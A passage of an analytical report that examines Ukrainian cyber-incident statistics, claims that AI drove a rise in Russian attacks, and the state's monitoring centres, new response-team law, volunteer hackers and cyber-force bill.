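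The second half of 2025 was in the previous year, so the wording is not exactly false, but most readers will take it to mean the same months of 2025. On that comparison, incidents rose from 67 to 234, an increase of about 250%, which is a tenth of the published figure. The 234 incidents are roughly double the 110 of late 2024.

CERT-UA may instead have changed its grading and moved more than a thousand medium-severity incidents down a grade. In that case, the larger number and CEPA's comparison with a year earlier could both be correct, but most of the rise would come from the change in grading.

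CERT-UA handled 400 more incidents in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before, so 225 additional low-severity incidents would account for more than half of the increase. They would still make up only about 7% of all incidents handled.

### Why the low grade is a poor measure

CERT-UA rates almost all the incidents it records as medium severity, including 2,895 of the 2,909 in the second half of 2025. If analysts had rated one in thirteen of those 2,895 as low severity instead, the number of low-severity incidents would have risen by 2,500% without any additional attacks. SSSCIP's two reports on 2025 do not explain how analysts distinguish low-severity incidents from medium ones, so outsiders cannot check whether that distinction has changed.

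The number of low-severity incidents also fell, from 110 to 67 to 9, over the eighteen months in which SSSCIP first reported malware written with AI and APT28 tried out LAMEHUG. Nobody suggested that AI had caused that fall, so it would be odd to treat the later rise as evidence of AI's effect without explaining why the number fell first.

Some of the new low-severity incidents may be reports from private citizens. CERT-UA handled about 200 incidents aimed at citizens between January and September 2026, up from about 80 in the same months of 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026). Pakholchenko warned that the increase did not necessarily mean more attacks, because citizens had become more aware and were contacting his agency more often. He did not say how CERT-UA grades these incidents, but an attempt to steal one person's Telegram password would probably get the lowest grade.

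### How fast the total is growing

The total of 3,309 incidents in the first half of 2026 was 9.6% higher than a year earlier, which is slow growth by Ukrainian standards. CERT-UA registered 2,194 incidents in 2022, 2,543 in 2023 and 4,315 in 2024, according to Orange Cyberdefense's *Offense is the best defense*, and the two half-years of 2025 add up to 5,927. The total therefore rose by 70% in 2024 and 37% in 2025. If AI were the main reason for the increase, growth should have sped up as more attackers used AI, unless something else was holding it back.

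SSSCIP thought better defences might be one reason why the number of incidents fell slightly in the second half of 2025. It was the first year since the invasion in which the second half had fewer incidents than the first. Without AI, the number might have kept falling in 2026. The totals do not rule this out, but they do not support it either.

The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says the country recorded nearly 6,000 cyberattacks in 2025, 37% more than in 2024. Both the total and the growth match CERT-UA's figures, so this is almost certainly the same count and should not be treated as a second source.

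Growth looks much faster for January to September 2026. Pakholchenko told Dorosh that CERT-UA had handled 4,839 incidents, 22.4% more than the 3,955 in the same months of 2025. Subtracting the half-year totals leaves 1,530 incidents for July to September 2026 and 937 for the same quarter of 2025. That is a rise of 63%, but it may not mean that something dramatic happened in the summer of 2026.

But the third quarter of 2025 was unusually quiet. In the next quarter CERT-UA handled 1,972 incidents, more than twice as many. The 1,530 incidents in the third quarter of 2026 were fewer than that, and fewer than the average of about 1,650 per quarter in the first half of 2026. Attacks therefore did not speed up in the third quarter of 2026, unless CERT-UA has revised its earlier totals, which would make the subtraction inaccurate.

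Incident counts from short periods have misled people before. UNITED24 Media's *Inside Ukraine’s New Digital Defense Strategy to Counter Russian Cyber Onslaught* (2025) reported more than 1,500 incidents in the first quarter of 2025 and concluded that Russia's campaign was clearly accelerating. The next quarter had about as many incidents, and the one after that had far fewer.

### What kinds of incident increased

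If AI mainly helps attackers write messages and build fake websites, phishing should have grown faster than other kinds of attack, and there is some sign that it did. Phishing made up 27% of incidents (about 815) in the first half of 2025. A year later, social engineering made up 31% (about 1,025), according to LB.ua. If CERT-UA means roughly the same thing by the two terms, phishing accounts for about 210 of the 291 additional incidents.

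Malware infections, by contrast, fell from 21% of incidents to 15%, or from about 630 to about 500. Attackers apparently tried to deceive more people but infected fewer computers, as far as CERT-UA could see.

The figures for the first nine months of 2026 make the evidence for growth in phishing look weaker. Pakholchenko put information gathering, a category that includes phishing, at 24.2% of incidents, or about 1,170. Since 1,025 of these came in the first half, fewer than 150 are left for July to September. Phishing is unlikely to have fallen that sharply without Pakholchenko mentioning it, so CERT-UA probably classified incidents differently in the two sets of figures. If so, the growth in phishing during the first half may also be partly a result of how incidents were classified.

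Local authorities accounted for 34% of incidents in the first half of 2025 and 37% a year later, an increase of about 200 incidents. CERT-UA says attackers use AI to adapt phishing to particular regions, a tactic that would reach victims such as town councils. But SSSCIP has also been setting up regional response teams, and by October 2026 every region had one. Local staff can now report suspicious emails that they might once have deleted to a team nearby. The increase could therefore reflect more attacks on local authorities or more reporting by them, and these figures don't show which.

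### What Ukrainian officials say about AI

CERT-UA does not count incidents involving AI separately, so Pakholchenko could not compare their number with 2025. He did say that attackers use AI "significantly more often" (Interfax-Ukraine's translation) than a year earlier.

These statements are compatible, because people who read phishing emails every day can notice a change without counting it. But their impression is less reliable than a count, especially as they are now looking for AI and may attribute any well-written email to it.

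All the uses of AI he listed, from phishing messages to malware code, are part of preparing an attack. He did not mention AI agents moving from machine to machine, but he did not present his list as complete.

Pakholchenko also made the best argument for Ilves and Rogers's explanation, which is that AI lets people with few skills carry out attacks. Amateurs' attacks would often fail or do little damage, and analysts might well put them in the lowest grade. Many unskilled attackers using chatbots could therefore produce a rise much like the one Ilves and Rogers describe. To confirm this, CERT-UA would have to show that such people carried out the additional attacks using AI, and it has published no evidence of this.

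When CERT-UA's total for the first half of 2026 came out in July, Компьютерное Обозрение also reported that attackers were increasingly using AI, which made their campaigns larger and more convincing. It did not attribute the 9.6% increase to AI. Ilves and Rogers do attribute the increase in low-severity incidents to AI.

Other Ukrainian claims about Russia's use of AI vary in strength. Vitaliy Balashov, a deputy minister for digital transformation, said only that some of the attacks seen by the security operations centre of the state enterprise Diia may involve AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine. A report by the National Security and Defense Council describes a dramatic expansion of Russia's use of AI in cyber operations over a year, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Russia is deploying AI-powered malware on the battlefield*. Yehor Aushev, a private cybersecurity expert, told LB.ua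 in June 2026 that Russians use AI in 95% of their attacks.

Aushev did not explain how he arrived at 95%, and the national response team, which sees far more attacks than he does, says it cannot give a number. He may be right if he counts every attacker who asks a chatbot to correct an email. A high figure also helps the argument he used it to make, that Western partners should restrict Russia's access to AI much as they had restricted its use of the satellite internet service Starlink.

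### Explanations that do not need AI

Attackers can increase their output by sharing what works. In August 2025, a flaw in WinRAR, a popular program for opening compressed files, became public. By September, CERT-UA was finding emails with archives that exploited it to put a malicious file where Windows would run it at the next login. Gamaredon was the first group CERT-UA caught doing this, and Sandworm and others followed. SSSCIP noted more generally that effective methods now spread quickly from one group to another. The WinRAR flaw may be one reason the last quarter of 2025 was so busy.

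In the second half of 2025, SSSCIP also saw hackers check whether they could still get into systems they had broken into before, and some succeeded because nobody had fixed the original weakness. An organisation that cleans its computers but keeps the same passwords can therefore appear in the statistics twice. Together with the additional recruits that Potii described, these habits could account for a 9.6% increase without AI, though AI may also have contributed.

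CERT-UA could make the question easier to answer by marking the incidents in which analysts found signs of AI and noting how strong the signs were. It could then track the number of these incidents over time and test whether low-severity incidents involve AI more often than others, though it would still miss attackers who hide their use of AI.

### What CERT-UA counts and misses

These statistics include failed attacks as well as successful break-ins. Malware distribution, the largest category in the first half of 2026 at 33%, includes harmful files that never infected anyone. The total therefore depends heavily on how many failed attempts CERT-UA learns about.

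SSSCIP learns of more incidents every year. In its report on the first half of 2025, it wrote that its ability to detect infections was "constantly improving" and that this affected the figures, though it believed attacks were also intensifying. It did not estimate how much of the growth came from better detection and how much from more intense attacks. For example, if SSSCIP installs monitoring sensors in another ministry and finds an infection that has been there for months, the count rises even if the attackers have done nothing new.

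Analysts also have to decide what counts as one incident. In the first half of 2025, CERT-UA found attackers exploiting flaws in the email program Roundcube and treated this as a single incident. The activity peaked in the following months, and CERT-UA then gave it its own threat cluster number, UAC-0233.

CERT-UA's count also misses many incidents that military units deal with through their own cyber defence teams. The recorded number of attacks on the security and defence sector fell in the second half of 2025, but SSSCIP warned that this "does not accurately reflect the situation". This gap matters because Russian attackers are especially interested in soldiers. A change in how many incidents the military passes on could make CERT-UA's total jump or hide a real increase in attacks.

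### Other counts and assessments

The State Cyber Protection Centre's count is much smaller than CERT-UA's, and it fell by more than half while CERT-UA's grew. The centre recorded 535 incidents in the first half of 2025 and 248 in the first half of 2026, the latter according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Державний центр кіберзахисту в першому півріччі опрацював 248 кіберінцидентів* (2026).

The choice of starting point also matters here. The State Cyber Protection Centre's annual report gives 730 incidents for 2025, which leaves 195 for the second half. The 248 incidents of early 2026 are 27% more than in those six months, but fewer than in the first half of 2025.

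The centre's count also depends on what its staff classify as an incident. They processed about 17,300 security events in 2025, roughly 24 for every incident they reported, so a slightly stricter rule could have reduced the count considerably. Still, a large wave of AI-assisted attacks on the government should have left some trace in its networks, and the centre's count does not show one.

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) reports yet another trend. It dealt with about 800 cyberattacks in 2020, 1,400 in 2021 and 4,500 in 2022, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Ukraine Calls on Industry for Expertise in the Cyber War with Russia*. In 2025 it repelled more than 2,300, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s Security Service repels over 2,300 enemy cyberattacks in 2025*. The SBU's figure was about twice CERT-UA's in 2022 but less than half of it by 2025. Because the SBU's count roughly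 halved over those three years while CERT-UA's nearly tripled, the two agencies must be counting different things. The SBU presumably leaves out much of the routine phishing that CERT-UA counts.

Microsoft's figures have the advantage of not depending on Ukrainians reporting attacks to their government. In the first half of 2026 Ukraine was the third most frequently targeted country in the world, behind the United States and Israel, and the first in Europe, up from fifth and third in 2025, according to the *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2026* as summarised by Interfax-Ukraine (2026). Ukraine accounted for 4.8% of victims worldwide and 14% of the activity Microsoft recorded from Russian state hackers.

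Ukraine's higher rank could reflect more attacks on Ukraine or fewer on other countries. The 4.8% covers victims of all attackers, including ordinary criminals. Microsoft also sees mainly attacks on its own customers, and Interfax-Ukraine's summary of the ranking does not mention AI. The 14% means that most of the Russian state activity Microsoft sees is aimed at other countries.

The best independent support for Ilves and Rogers comes from Dutch military intelligence, which has its own sources and plays no part in Ukraine's defence ministries or agencies. According to LB.ua's summary, which relies on Politico, the service's report on Russia's partly automated attacks found that work that once took hackers hours now takes seconds. This makes an increase in attacks plausible. But the Dutch service was writing about Europe, and the summary gives no count of attacks, so it cannot confirm the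 2,500% figure or any other for Ukraine.

### More incidents, fewer serious ones

The most serious incidents have become rare. CERT-UA recorded 367 critical and high-severity incidents in 2023, 59 in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Changes in grading could explain part of this fall and part of the rise in low-severity incidents. But the Estonian Information System Authority found that no cyberattack in 2025 had a major effect on Ukrainian society, which supports the view that the fall was largely real.

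However, severity grades capture sabotage better than spying. People notice within minutes when hackers cut off a telephone network, but a drone company may not find out for months that hackers have copied its mailbox using a valid login token, as the group that used Claude did. Until the company finds out, the theft is neither graded nor counted.

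## How the Ukrainian state detects and answers attacks

A representative of the Security Service of Ukraine told parliament's digital transformation committee in April 2026 that the service had checked a number of defence companies in 2025 and found hackers already inside some of their systems. The State Cyber Protection Centre monitors government networks around the clock and is mainly responsible for finding such break-ins there.

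### How the monitoring works

The Centre can install a sensor at the edge of an institution's network, or inside it, to monitor traffic. Such a sensor could detect LAMEHUG's connections to Hugging Face, for example, but not what a program does on the computer. To monitor that, the Centre installs software called endpoint detection and response on computers and servers.

Many institutions already have their own protective software. The Centre can collect the logs, or records of activity, from this software and analyse them centrally to find patterns that no single institution could see. A failed login at one town hall means little, but failed logins from the same unfamiliar internet address at six town halls within an hour are probably an attack.

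The Centre's analysts also use data from firewalls and login systems. Without login data, they would probably miss attacks like GTG-20006's device code phishing.

By the end of 2025, the State Cyber Protection Centre had 93 network sensors in place and was monitoring about 46,500 computers and servers, according to its *Vulnerability Detection and Cyber Incident/Cyber Attack Response System 2025 Annual Report*. It had its own software on about 14,500 of these machines and relied on institutions' logs for the other 32,000.

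Between 2022 and 2026, the number of organisations using these two services rose from three to 320, and the number of connected machines rose from 500 to 60,000, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Держспецзв’язку розбудовує мережу регіональних SOC* (2026). A July headline in the same publication put the number of machines the Centre monitors at 81,000, so the 60,000 and 81,000 figures probably cover different things.

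Even by the larger figure, much of the country is uncovered. Ukraine's register of critical infrastructure lists more than 4,600 facilities, according to the National Security and Defense Council's review of the country's cyber defences, *Огляд національної системи кібербезпеки України 2025*. The State Cyber Protection Centre's *Vulnerability Detection and Cyber Incident/Cyber Attack Response System 2025 Annual Report H1* reports that in mid-2025 the Centre protected 47 government organisations and 39 local authorities, but only five organisations in energy and three in healthcare. Ukraine has well over a thousand municipalities, and local authorities accounted for more than a third of CERT-UA's incidents that year.

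These figures overstate the gap, because one company can own many facilities and large companies can buy similar protection elsewhere. But the town water company would probably have neither the Centre's sensors nor its own security team.

### From an alert to a public warning

Компьютерное Обозрение reported that the Centre's system processed more than 141.5 million security events in the first half of 2026. An event can be as ordinary as a blocked connection. The events led to about 9,500 alerts, and the analysts dealt with 248 incidents.

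The Centre linked 164 of its 535 incidents in the first half of 2025 to Gamaredon, a group that spread its malware by email and on USB flash drives. A typical case might begin when a clerk in a regional administration opens an attachment to one of the group's emails. The attachment starts a script, which contacts a server that no computer in the building has contacted before. The monitoring software on the clerk's computer reports both events to the Centre.

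The system compares both events with traces of earlier attacks and raises an alert. Neither event proves an attack, so an analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as a script that the administration's own technician wrote. If there is none, the analyst records an incident. The institution then disconnects the computer, and specialists check whether the attackers have reached other computers.

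They also compare the malware and its server with CERT-UA's threat clusters. In 2025 the Centre matched 339 of its 730 incidents, or 46%, to a known cluster. When the analysts find a match, they know what else to look for. If the cluster usually leaves copies of its malware on flash drives, for example, they need to find every drive the clerk has used.

Companies and private citizens also report attacks to CERT-UA, so it can link the attack on the clerk's computer to victims whom the Centre does not monitor. It shares the technical traces through MISP, a platform from which other organisations' security tools can load them automatically. The platform had 373 users in the first half of 2026. If the attack is new or widespread, CERT-UA may also publish a notice on its website. It published one about LAMEHUG a week after the first reports. People who don't use MISP can read the notice and learn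 of the attack, but the attackers can also read it and learn that the Ukrainians have found them.

To protect the many people who will never read such a notice, more than 500 internet providers use a national filter that stops their customers from opening known phishing sites. The filter has blocked about 72,000 sites linked to financial fraud, many of which imitated banks or government aid programmes, according to the National Security and Defense Council. It works equally well against fake sites made with AI, but only after someone has identified them, and by then a page aimed at one region's officials may already have deceived them.

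These figures do not show how quickly the state reacts. In December 2025, 24 Канал asked Vitaliy Balashov, then a deputy digital minister, about response times. He thought averages would be misleading and referred the question to CERT-UA. He left the post around the beginning of December 2026, according to Mediasat's *Vitalii Balashov leaves post as Ukraine's deputy digital minister* (2026).

### Law 4336 and the new response teams

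In the same interview, Balashov pointed out that Ukraine had only one national response team. He thought state bodies could get help faster if they also hired private companies, which the law allowed them to do.

Parliament had already adopted Law 4336 of 27 March 2025 to spread the work. The law made CERT-UA the national response team and provided for sectoral and regional teams to work with it, as SSSCIP noted in its report on the first half of that year. A sectoral team serves one industry, such as energy, and a regional team helps institutions in its part of the country.

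The law also requires owners of state systems to report every incident to the responsible team. Each state body must have a head of cyber protection, who may not also be in charge of its digital transformation. This rule makes sense because someone who wants to launch an online service quickly should not decide whether it is safe. SSSCIP can now give owners of information systems and critical infrastructure binding orders to prevent an incident or limit its effects.

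Much of this law came from the West, although Ilves and Rogers present Ukraine's defences as a model for the West. SSSCIP's Pakholchenko said the law brought in rules from NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, and that Ukraine had implemented about 80% of the directive, according to Glavcom's *Кібербезпека України* (2026). His colleague Andrii Holovenko said the new system was based on American standards. It replaced a way of certifying computer systems that Ukraine had used since the early 2000s.

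SSSCIP needed more than a year to turn the law into working rules. Its representative told the parliamentary committee that by April 2026 it had prepared 16 government acts and 15 orders of its own, and that it planned to finish the rest by the end of the year. Also in April, SSSCIP approved a procedure for CERT-UA to hand tasks to sectoral and regional teams, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *CERT-UA делегуватиме завдання галузевим та регіональним командам CSIRT*. An energy team could then contain an attack on a power company without tying up all of CERT-UA's specialists. The article does not give the number of tasks handed over.

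### How far the teams have got

In May 2026 SSSCIP's head, Oleksandr Potii, said that every region would have a team by the end of 2028, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Держспецзв'язку планує до кінця 2028р сформувати по команді кіберзахисту в кожній області*. In October Pakholchenko told Dorosh that every region already had one, but that each was only a core of specialists working with whatever resources were available locally.

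SSSCIP eventually wants a full centre in every region, with a response team, a 24-hour SOC and a place for training. Pakholchenko has called the centres a cyber "ambulance" service, according to InternetUA's *Регіональні центри кіберзахисту та CISO Campus* (2026). But in April SSSCIP told the parliamentary committee that it planned nine centres over the next two or three years, each serving several regions. One in western Ukraine was almost ready. The nine may be a first stage, since Ukraine has 24 regions besides Crimea and the cities of Kyiv and Sevastopol.

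Progress has been slow partly because a new centre needs a building that can protect its specialists, who Pakholchenko said are targets for the enemy. The Security Service of Ukraine already has a cyber centre in every region, but it focuses on spying and sabotage, so a town hall with an ordinary malware infection still needs SSSCIP's help.

In late October, nineteen months after parliament adopted Law 4336, the digital minister, Oksana Ferchuk, was still urging state bodies to finish forming their cyber teams in the coming weeks (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026). She probably meant the teams inside each institution, not the regional ones. The institutions had less than nineteen months to do this, because the government approved the procedure for appointing heads of cyber protection only on 26 November 2025.

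SSSCIP told the committee that Ukraine needed roughly 70,000 specialists to lead and staff this work. About 3,500 people graduated in cybersecurity in 2025, so at that rate it would take 20 years to train enough, even if none of them joined a private company or moved abroad. The National Security and Defense Council says the state pays less than the market and has found no lasting solution to this.

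In its review, the Council also considers the rules less complete than SSSCIP does. In April 2026 Pakholchenko said that the national response plan already set out how to classify incidents, whom to notify and by when. The Council, whose staff were writing the review at about that time, found that the incident classification and standard forms institutions need to meet their duty to report still needed more detail. It also found that many institutions mainly clean up after attacks instead of preventing them, and it called the gap between Kyiv and the regions critical. The Council had little reason to exaggerate these problems, because its own coordination centre oversees the system.

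Ilves and Rogers write that the official bodies have yet to match the speed of the informal networks. The regional teams are an attempt to fix this and could bring help closer to town halls. But the state is creating them under a national law, with tasks assigned by CERT-UA, so they do not fit the description of Ukraine's defence as bottom-up.

### The Sandworm relay investigation

*Cyber Threats* describes SSSCIP's best published example of its methods, an investigation from the second half of 2025. Sandworm, which the agency labels UAC-0002 in this paper, had broken into a critical infrastructure facility. CERT-UA does not name the facility or say what the hackers did there. The investigators found the cause, removed it and changed the passwords.

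CERT-UA then had the facility's logs checked for further attempts to use the accounts that the hackers had taken over. The stolen passwords no longer worked. An employee might still type an old password by mistake, but repeated attempts from unfamiliar addresses would suggest that the hackers were trying to get back in.

All the attempts failed. They came from several internet addresses in Ukraine, where the facility's own staff might be expected to be, so blocking all foreign connections would not have stopped them. The investigators compared the addresses and found that each belonged to a network device, such as a router, whose administration page was open to anyone on the internet.

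They then examined the devices and found that someone had switched on built-in functions that relay other people's traffic. An administrator might use these functions for legitimate reasons, so the devices did not need any malware that an antivirus program could find. Sandworm could send its traffic through such a device in Ukraine, and the facility would see only the device's address. The hackers often routed traffic through several devices in a row, and sometimes through websites they had hacked, to make their attacks harder to trace.

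A few failed logins at one facility had led CERT-UA to the hijacked devices. By watching the traffic that passed through them, CERT-UA could identify other hijacked devices and organisations that Sandworm was probably attacking. It could then warn these organisations, perhaps before they had noticed anything.

CERT-UA does not say how many devices and possible victims it found, so it is hard to judge how much damage the investigation prevented. It also does not explain how it gained access to the devices, which presumably belonged to companies or households unaware of what was happening. It does not mention AI on either side. AI can search logs quickly, but the investigators found the clue in the logs because they kept looking after the facility was working again and asked what the addresses had in common.

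### Why attackers come back

Like Sandworm, other hackers went back to their earlier victims, and some of those who tried in late 2025 regained access. CERT-UA warned that an organisation risks being breached again if it only restores its systems, or blocks the activity it has seen, without finding out how the attackers got in.

The town water company could easily make this mistake. Its technician might wipe the accountant's computer and restore her files, and she would be back at work by the next morning. But the attackers would still have the administrator's password they found on her computer, and could still use it to get into the file server. If they waited a few months to do so, the company might treat the second break-in as a new attack.

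CERT-UA recommends fixing known flaws, changing passwords, limiting who can reach administration pages and checking remote-access settings. These steps are not difficult for a specialist, but they take time, and a small organisation under pressure to restore its services may not have a specialist. The regional teams could help most with this work, if they have enough people to stay after the emergency.

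### Bug hunters and scanning

Ilves and Rogers write that bug hunters "use AI to scan government agency networks". Bug hunters have permission to look for security flaws in other people's systems and are rewarded for reporting them. The practice is older than today's AI tools. In December 2020 the Ministry of Digital Transformation invited hackers to test the Diia app through Bugcrowd, an American platform that organises such programmes.

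Government resolution 1580 of 3 December 2025 sets rules for scanning systems, assessing their security and coordinated disclosure of flaws, including through the EU's vulnerability database. It gives these activities a clearer legal basis. The National Security and Defense Council does not mention rewards or AI in its summary of the resolution.

Bug hunters in Ukraine very probably use AI, since models have become good at finding software flaws. But Ilves and Rogers do not name a programme or an agency that took part, or say how many flaws were found, and no Ukrainian agency seems to have published such results.

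The State Cyber Protection Centre publishes results for its own scans but does not say that it used AI. In the first half of 2026 it scanned the public systems of 85 organisations and found 1,746 vulnerabilities, according to Компьютерное Обозрение. Outdated or vulnerable components accounted for 44% of them and configuration mistakes for 20%. The Centre also audited 13 sites and found 844 shortcomings. By late July, institutions had fixed a quarter of the problems found.

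Some of them may have had only a few weeks to do so. Still, these figures suggest that finding flaws is not the main difficulty. If AI helped the Centre find twice as many, the same overworked administrators would have twice as many to fix. AI would be more useful to them if it could also identify the flaws attackers were most likely to exploit.

### Sorting alerts and tracing connections

Ilves and Rogers also write that AI tools separate real threats from the false alarms that scans produce. In October 2026 Balashov described a more modest role for AI, saying it mainly speeds up established SOC procedures, such as analysing logs, spotting patterns that may indicate an attack and responding to incidents, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026). Fakty's *Ворог застосовує ШІ для кібератак на Україну* (2026) reports that Ukrainian teams use commercial systems for this work but does not name the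 systems.

He said AI does routine work quickly and without tiring, but may miss something an experienced specialist would notice. He expected AI to make it somewhat easier to start a career in cyber defence, and the need for specialists to keep growing.

Balashov was less cautious about recognising attackers' use of AI. Fakty quotes him as saying that his colleagues could identify some AI-assisted attacks with almost 100% certainty, though in Interfax-Ukraine's English version he says only that some attacks "may" involve AI. He may have had evidence such as actions too fast for a person, but neither article gives the basis for his confidence.

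The Centre's 9,500 alerts in six months come to about 50 a day, which a well-staffed team can check for false alarms without AI. The harder task is reducing 141.5 million events to those 9,500 alerts, which security software has long done with fixed rules. AI could improve the selection by flagging events that the rules miss. To show that it does, the Centre would have to compare the two methods on the same events, and it has not published such a comparison.

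Ilves and Rogers also say that AI finds connections in huge databases that would take people days to find, but they do not say who uses it or in which database. In the Sandworm investigation, a program that compared failed logins across hundreds of organisations might have found the hijacked devices sooner. CERT-UA's shared platform already holds technical traces from many attacks, which could be useful for such a search, but the published accounts of the platform do not mention AI.

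### Small models for the army

The claim that small, specialised models let a few engineers protect large units of soldiers is the hardest to check, because Ilves and Rogers do not name a model, a unit or a result. The armed forces have good reason to keep such details secret.

The idea is reasonable. A small model trained for one task, such as recognising malicious files, can run on a unit's own computers without a constant internet connection and without sending sensitive data to a foreign company. It is also cheap enough to use on many machines. But a few engineers can also protect thousands of phones with ordinary management software, by installing updates remotely and blocking unknown apps. Without more information, it is impossible to tell how much the models add.

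Official accounts of the army's cyber defences deal mainly with people and organisation. In 2025 the armed forces began setting up a security operations centre (SOC) and created posts for cybersecurity officers in their new corps, according to the National Security and Defense Council. In April 2026 the defence ministry told the parliamentary committee that it was continuously monitoring its most important systems for unusual activity, but did not say whether it used AI to do so.

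### Tools in use and tools still planned

Ukrainian officials have given differing accounts of the government's progress in using AI for cyberdefence. Prime Minister Koretskyi said in October that key agencies could already use AI to repel attacks. Days later, Ferchuk said that Ukraine was studying ways to use AI tools against attacks of this kind. Both may be right, because some teams use commercial products with AI built in while the government is still deciding what else to adopt. But Ferchuk's remark raises doubts about Ilves and Rogers's account, because Ilves advises her ministry and describes a more advanced defence than the minister does.

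AI agents also appear to have been still at the planning stage for the state's main monitoring system. At the SOC Day Ukraine 2026 conference, Dmytro Liutin, a specialist at the State Cyber Protection Centre, presented a plan to use them to detect threats and respond to them. Компьютерное Обозрение reported this on 22 October, the day before Ilves and Rogers published their article.

SSSCIP reports success in reducing the number of attacks that get through, but it credits wider monitoring and earlier action. The Centre also says most of the methods attackers use to get in stop working if staff use accounts without administrator rights and their computers have basic security settings. An institution can make both changes without buying AI.

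The Centre will have to decide how much its agents may do without human approval. An agent that only writes summaries for analysts can do little harm if it is wrong. One that disconnects suspicious computers can stop an attack in seconds, perhaps before it spreads to a second machine, but at a power company a mistaken disconnection could shut down a system that engineers need. Компьютерное Обозрение's account of the plan does not say which kind of agent the Centre wants or when it expects to have them.

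## Volunteers, companies and foreign partners

Ilves and Rogers base their "bottom-up" description mainly on the chat groups that matched volunteers to tasks after the February 2022 invasion. Most of the volunteers came from private companies through professional contacts, and they worked outside any chain of command.

If the town water company had asked such a group for help, an engineer who knew pump controls might have handled the pumps while a Windows specialist worked on the accountant's computer, with neither in charge of the other. Help organised this way can be very fast, but only if someone at the company knows someone in the group.

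*The IT Army of Ukraine*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a more organised volunteer effort, at least part of which had government help from the start. In February 2022 Aushev, the cybersecurity expert who later said that 95% of Russian attacks involved AI, met Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, to discuss a volunteer corps. Aushev then worked with the Ministry of Defence to gather 1,000 to 1,500 specialists, who protected companies running critical infrastructure.

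The volunteers did not always have the right skills. For *Private-public initiatives for cybersecurity*, Axon, Saunders and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people from governments, companies and think tanks that were helping Ukraine or studying the help. Interviewees said that many Ukrainian experts had experience breaking into systems to test them. Ukraine needed people for the related but different job of watching a working network and finding intruders.

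Ilves and Rogers concede that volunteers tire and move on, and that the formal bodies are still slower than the informal networks. The National Security and Defense Council says mobilisation brought many people from private companies into the security and defence forces, so some of the specialists now work inside the formal bodies. Respondents to the CCDCOE survey wanted official channels that could exchange warnings as quickly as the chat groups do. Several also wanted permission to suspend some rules during an attack.

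CCDCOE found that the state hardly regulates volunteer cyber defence, except at critical infrastructure. If a volunteer shut down the wrong server while chasing an intruder, it might be unclear who was liable. Until 2025, the law on public-private partnerships did not list cybersecurity as a field in which the state could form them.

### The IT Army

The IT Army of Ukraine is a volunteer group that attacks Russian targets. Fedorov called for people to join on 26 February 2022, and the group's Telegram channel had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. The group mainly uses distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers send a website so much traffic that ordinary visitors cannot use it. Administrators posted targets two or three times a week, and volunteers attacked them with ready-made tools, according to *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

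Early victims included the websites of the Moscow Stock Exchange and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. CSIS mentions reports that the group hacked a power company near St Petersburg in October 2022 and caused outages. By August 2023 the channel was down to 170,000 subscribers, mainly because onlookers had left.

The IT Army may be more centrally directed than it looks. Researchers believe it has an in-house team with links to Ukrainian defence and intelligence, and a Dutch hacker who took part said 25 to 30 officials directed operations. But the group and Ukrainian officials say they have not worked together since Fedorov's first appeal, according to The Record's *How Ukraine’s volunteer hackers have created a ‘coordinated machine’ around low-level attacks*.

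Knocking a Russian bank's website offline may keep Russian specialists busy, but it does not otherwise protect a Ukrainian ministry. CCDCOE credits the IT Army with some defensive work and with sharing data on attacks, though it may be counting the work of groups like Aushev's. People disagreed from the beginning about how useful such volunteers were. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022) contrasts the popular idea that volunteers could change the course of the war with the view that cyber operations had been too slow and too minor to matter.

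### A reserve and a cyber force

Ukraine's main plan for giving civilian specialists a permanent role is bill 12349, which would create Cyber Forces within the armed forces. The bill reached parliament in December 2024 and passed its first reading in October 2025. It would put the military's offensive and defensive cyber operations under one command for the first time, according to The Record's *Ukraine takes steps to launch dedicated cyber force for offensive strikes*.

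The bill would also create a cyber reserve similar to the informal networks of 2022. Foreigners and stateless people could join if they passed selection, and reservists could work from anywhere in the world, according to SUD.UA's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine Prepare to Create Cyber Forces* (2026). Reservists would not have to become soldiers and could serve for a single task, The Kyiv Independent reported.

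Full-time staff who plan and run cyber defence would get 1.8 times the normal military salary for their post. Those who took part in a successful strategic operation to prevent armed aggression against Ukraine could receive up to 1,331,200 hryvnias. The Cyber Forces would mainly protect military systems and attack the enemy's, so town halls and water companies would still depend on SSSCIP's regional teams.

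The bill has been close to adoption for most of 2026. In January the staff of the National Security and Defense Council brought the General Staff, the defence ministry, military intelligence and members of parliament together to settle their differences over it. In February parliament's defence committee recommended adopting it, according to SUD.UA. By June parliament's staff had the text ready for the second reading.

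On 10 November Viktor Taran, a serviceman, complained that the bill was still stuck while parliament was rushing through a law on space forces that barely exist. In *Кибервойска Украины воюют без закона* (2026), he points out that military cyber units have been carrying out offensive operations since February 2022 without a proper legal basis. Rivalry between institutions may be part of the problem. Oleksandr Fediienko, a member of parliament, said they sometimes compete in cyberspace instead of countering the enemy, according to BlackSeaNews' *Україна отримала доступ до Резерву кібербезпеки ЄС* (2026).

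Ukraine has had more success getting help from abroad. In June 2026 it gained access to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. During a large attack, Ukraine can now ask for specialists from private companies that the EU has already vetted, whereas in 2022 it had to rely on whichever companies offered to help.

### State data in foreign clouds

Ukrainian law used to forbid moving state data to cloud services, which keep customers' data and programs on the provider's computers, often in several countries. Kott, Dubynskyi and colleagues (2024) write in *Russian Cyber Onslaught was Blunted by Ukrainian Cyber Resilience, not Merely Security* that Ukraine lifted the ban in the run-up to the invasion, while Axon and colleagues date the change to early in the war. Amazon Web Services then moved critical government data to data centres elsewhere in Europe.

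The move protected the data from soldiers and missiles as well as hackers. In Kherson, Russian forces seized local data centres and network equipment. In November 2026 Balashov, then deputy digital minister, said that Russia had struck Ukrainian data centres more than 30 times in two months, according to Delo.ua's *Талліннський механізм* (2026). Keeping data abroad gives less protection against spies. GTG-20006 copied files from its victims' cloud storage using valid login tokens, which worked wherever the servers were.

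### What the companies gave

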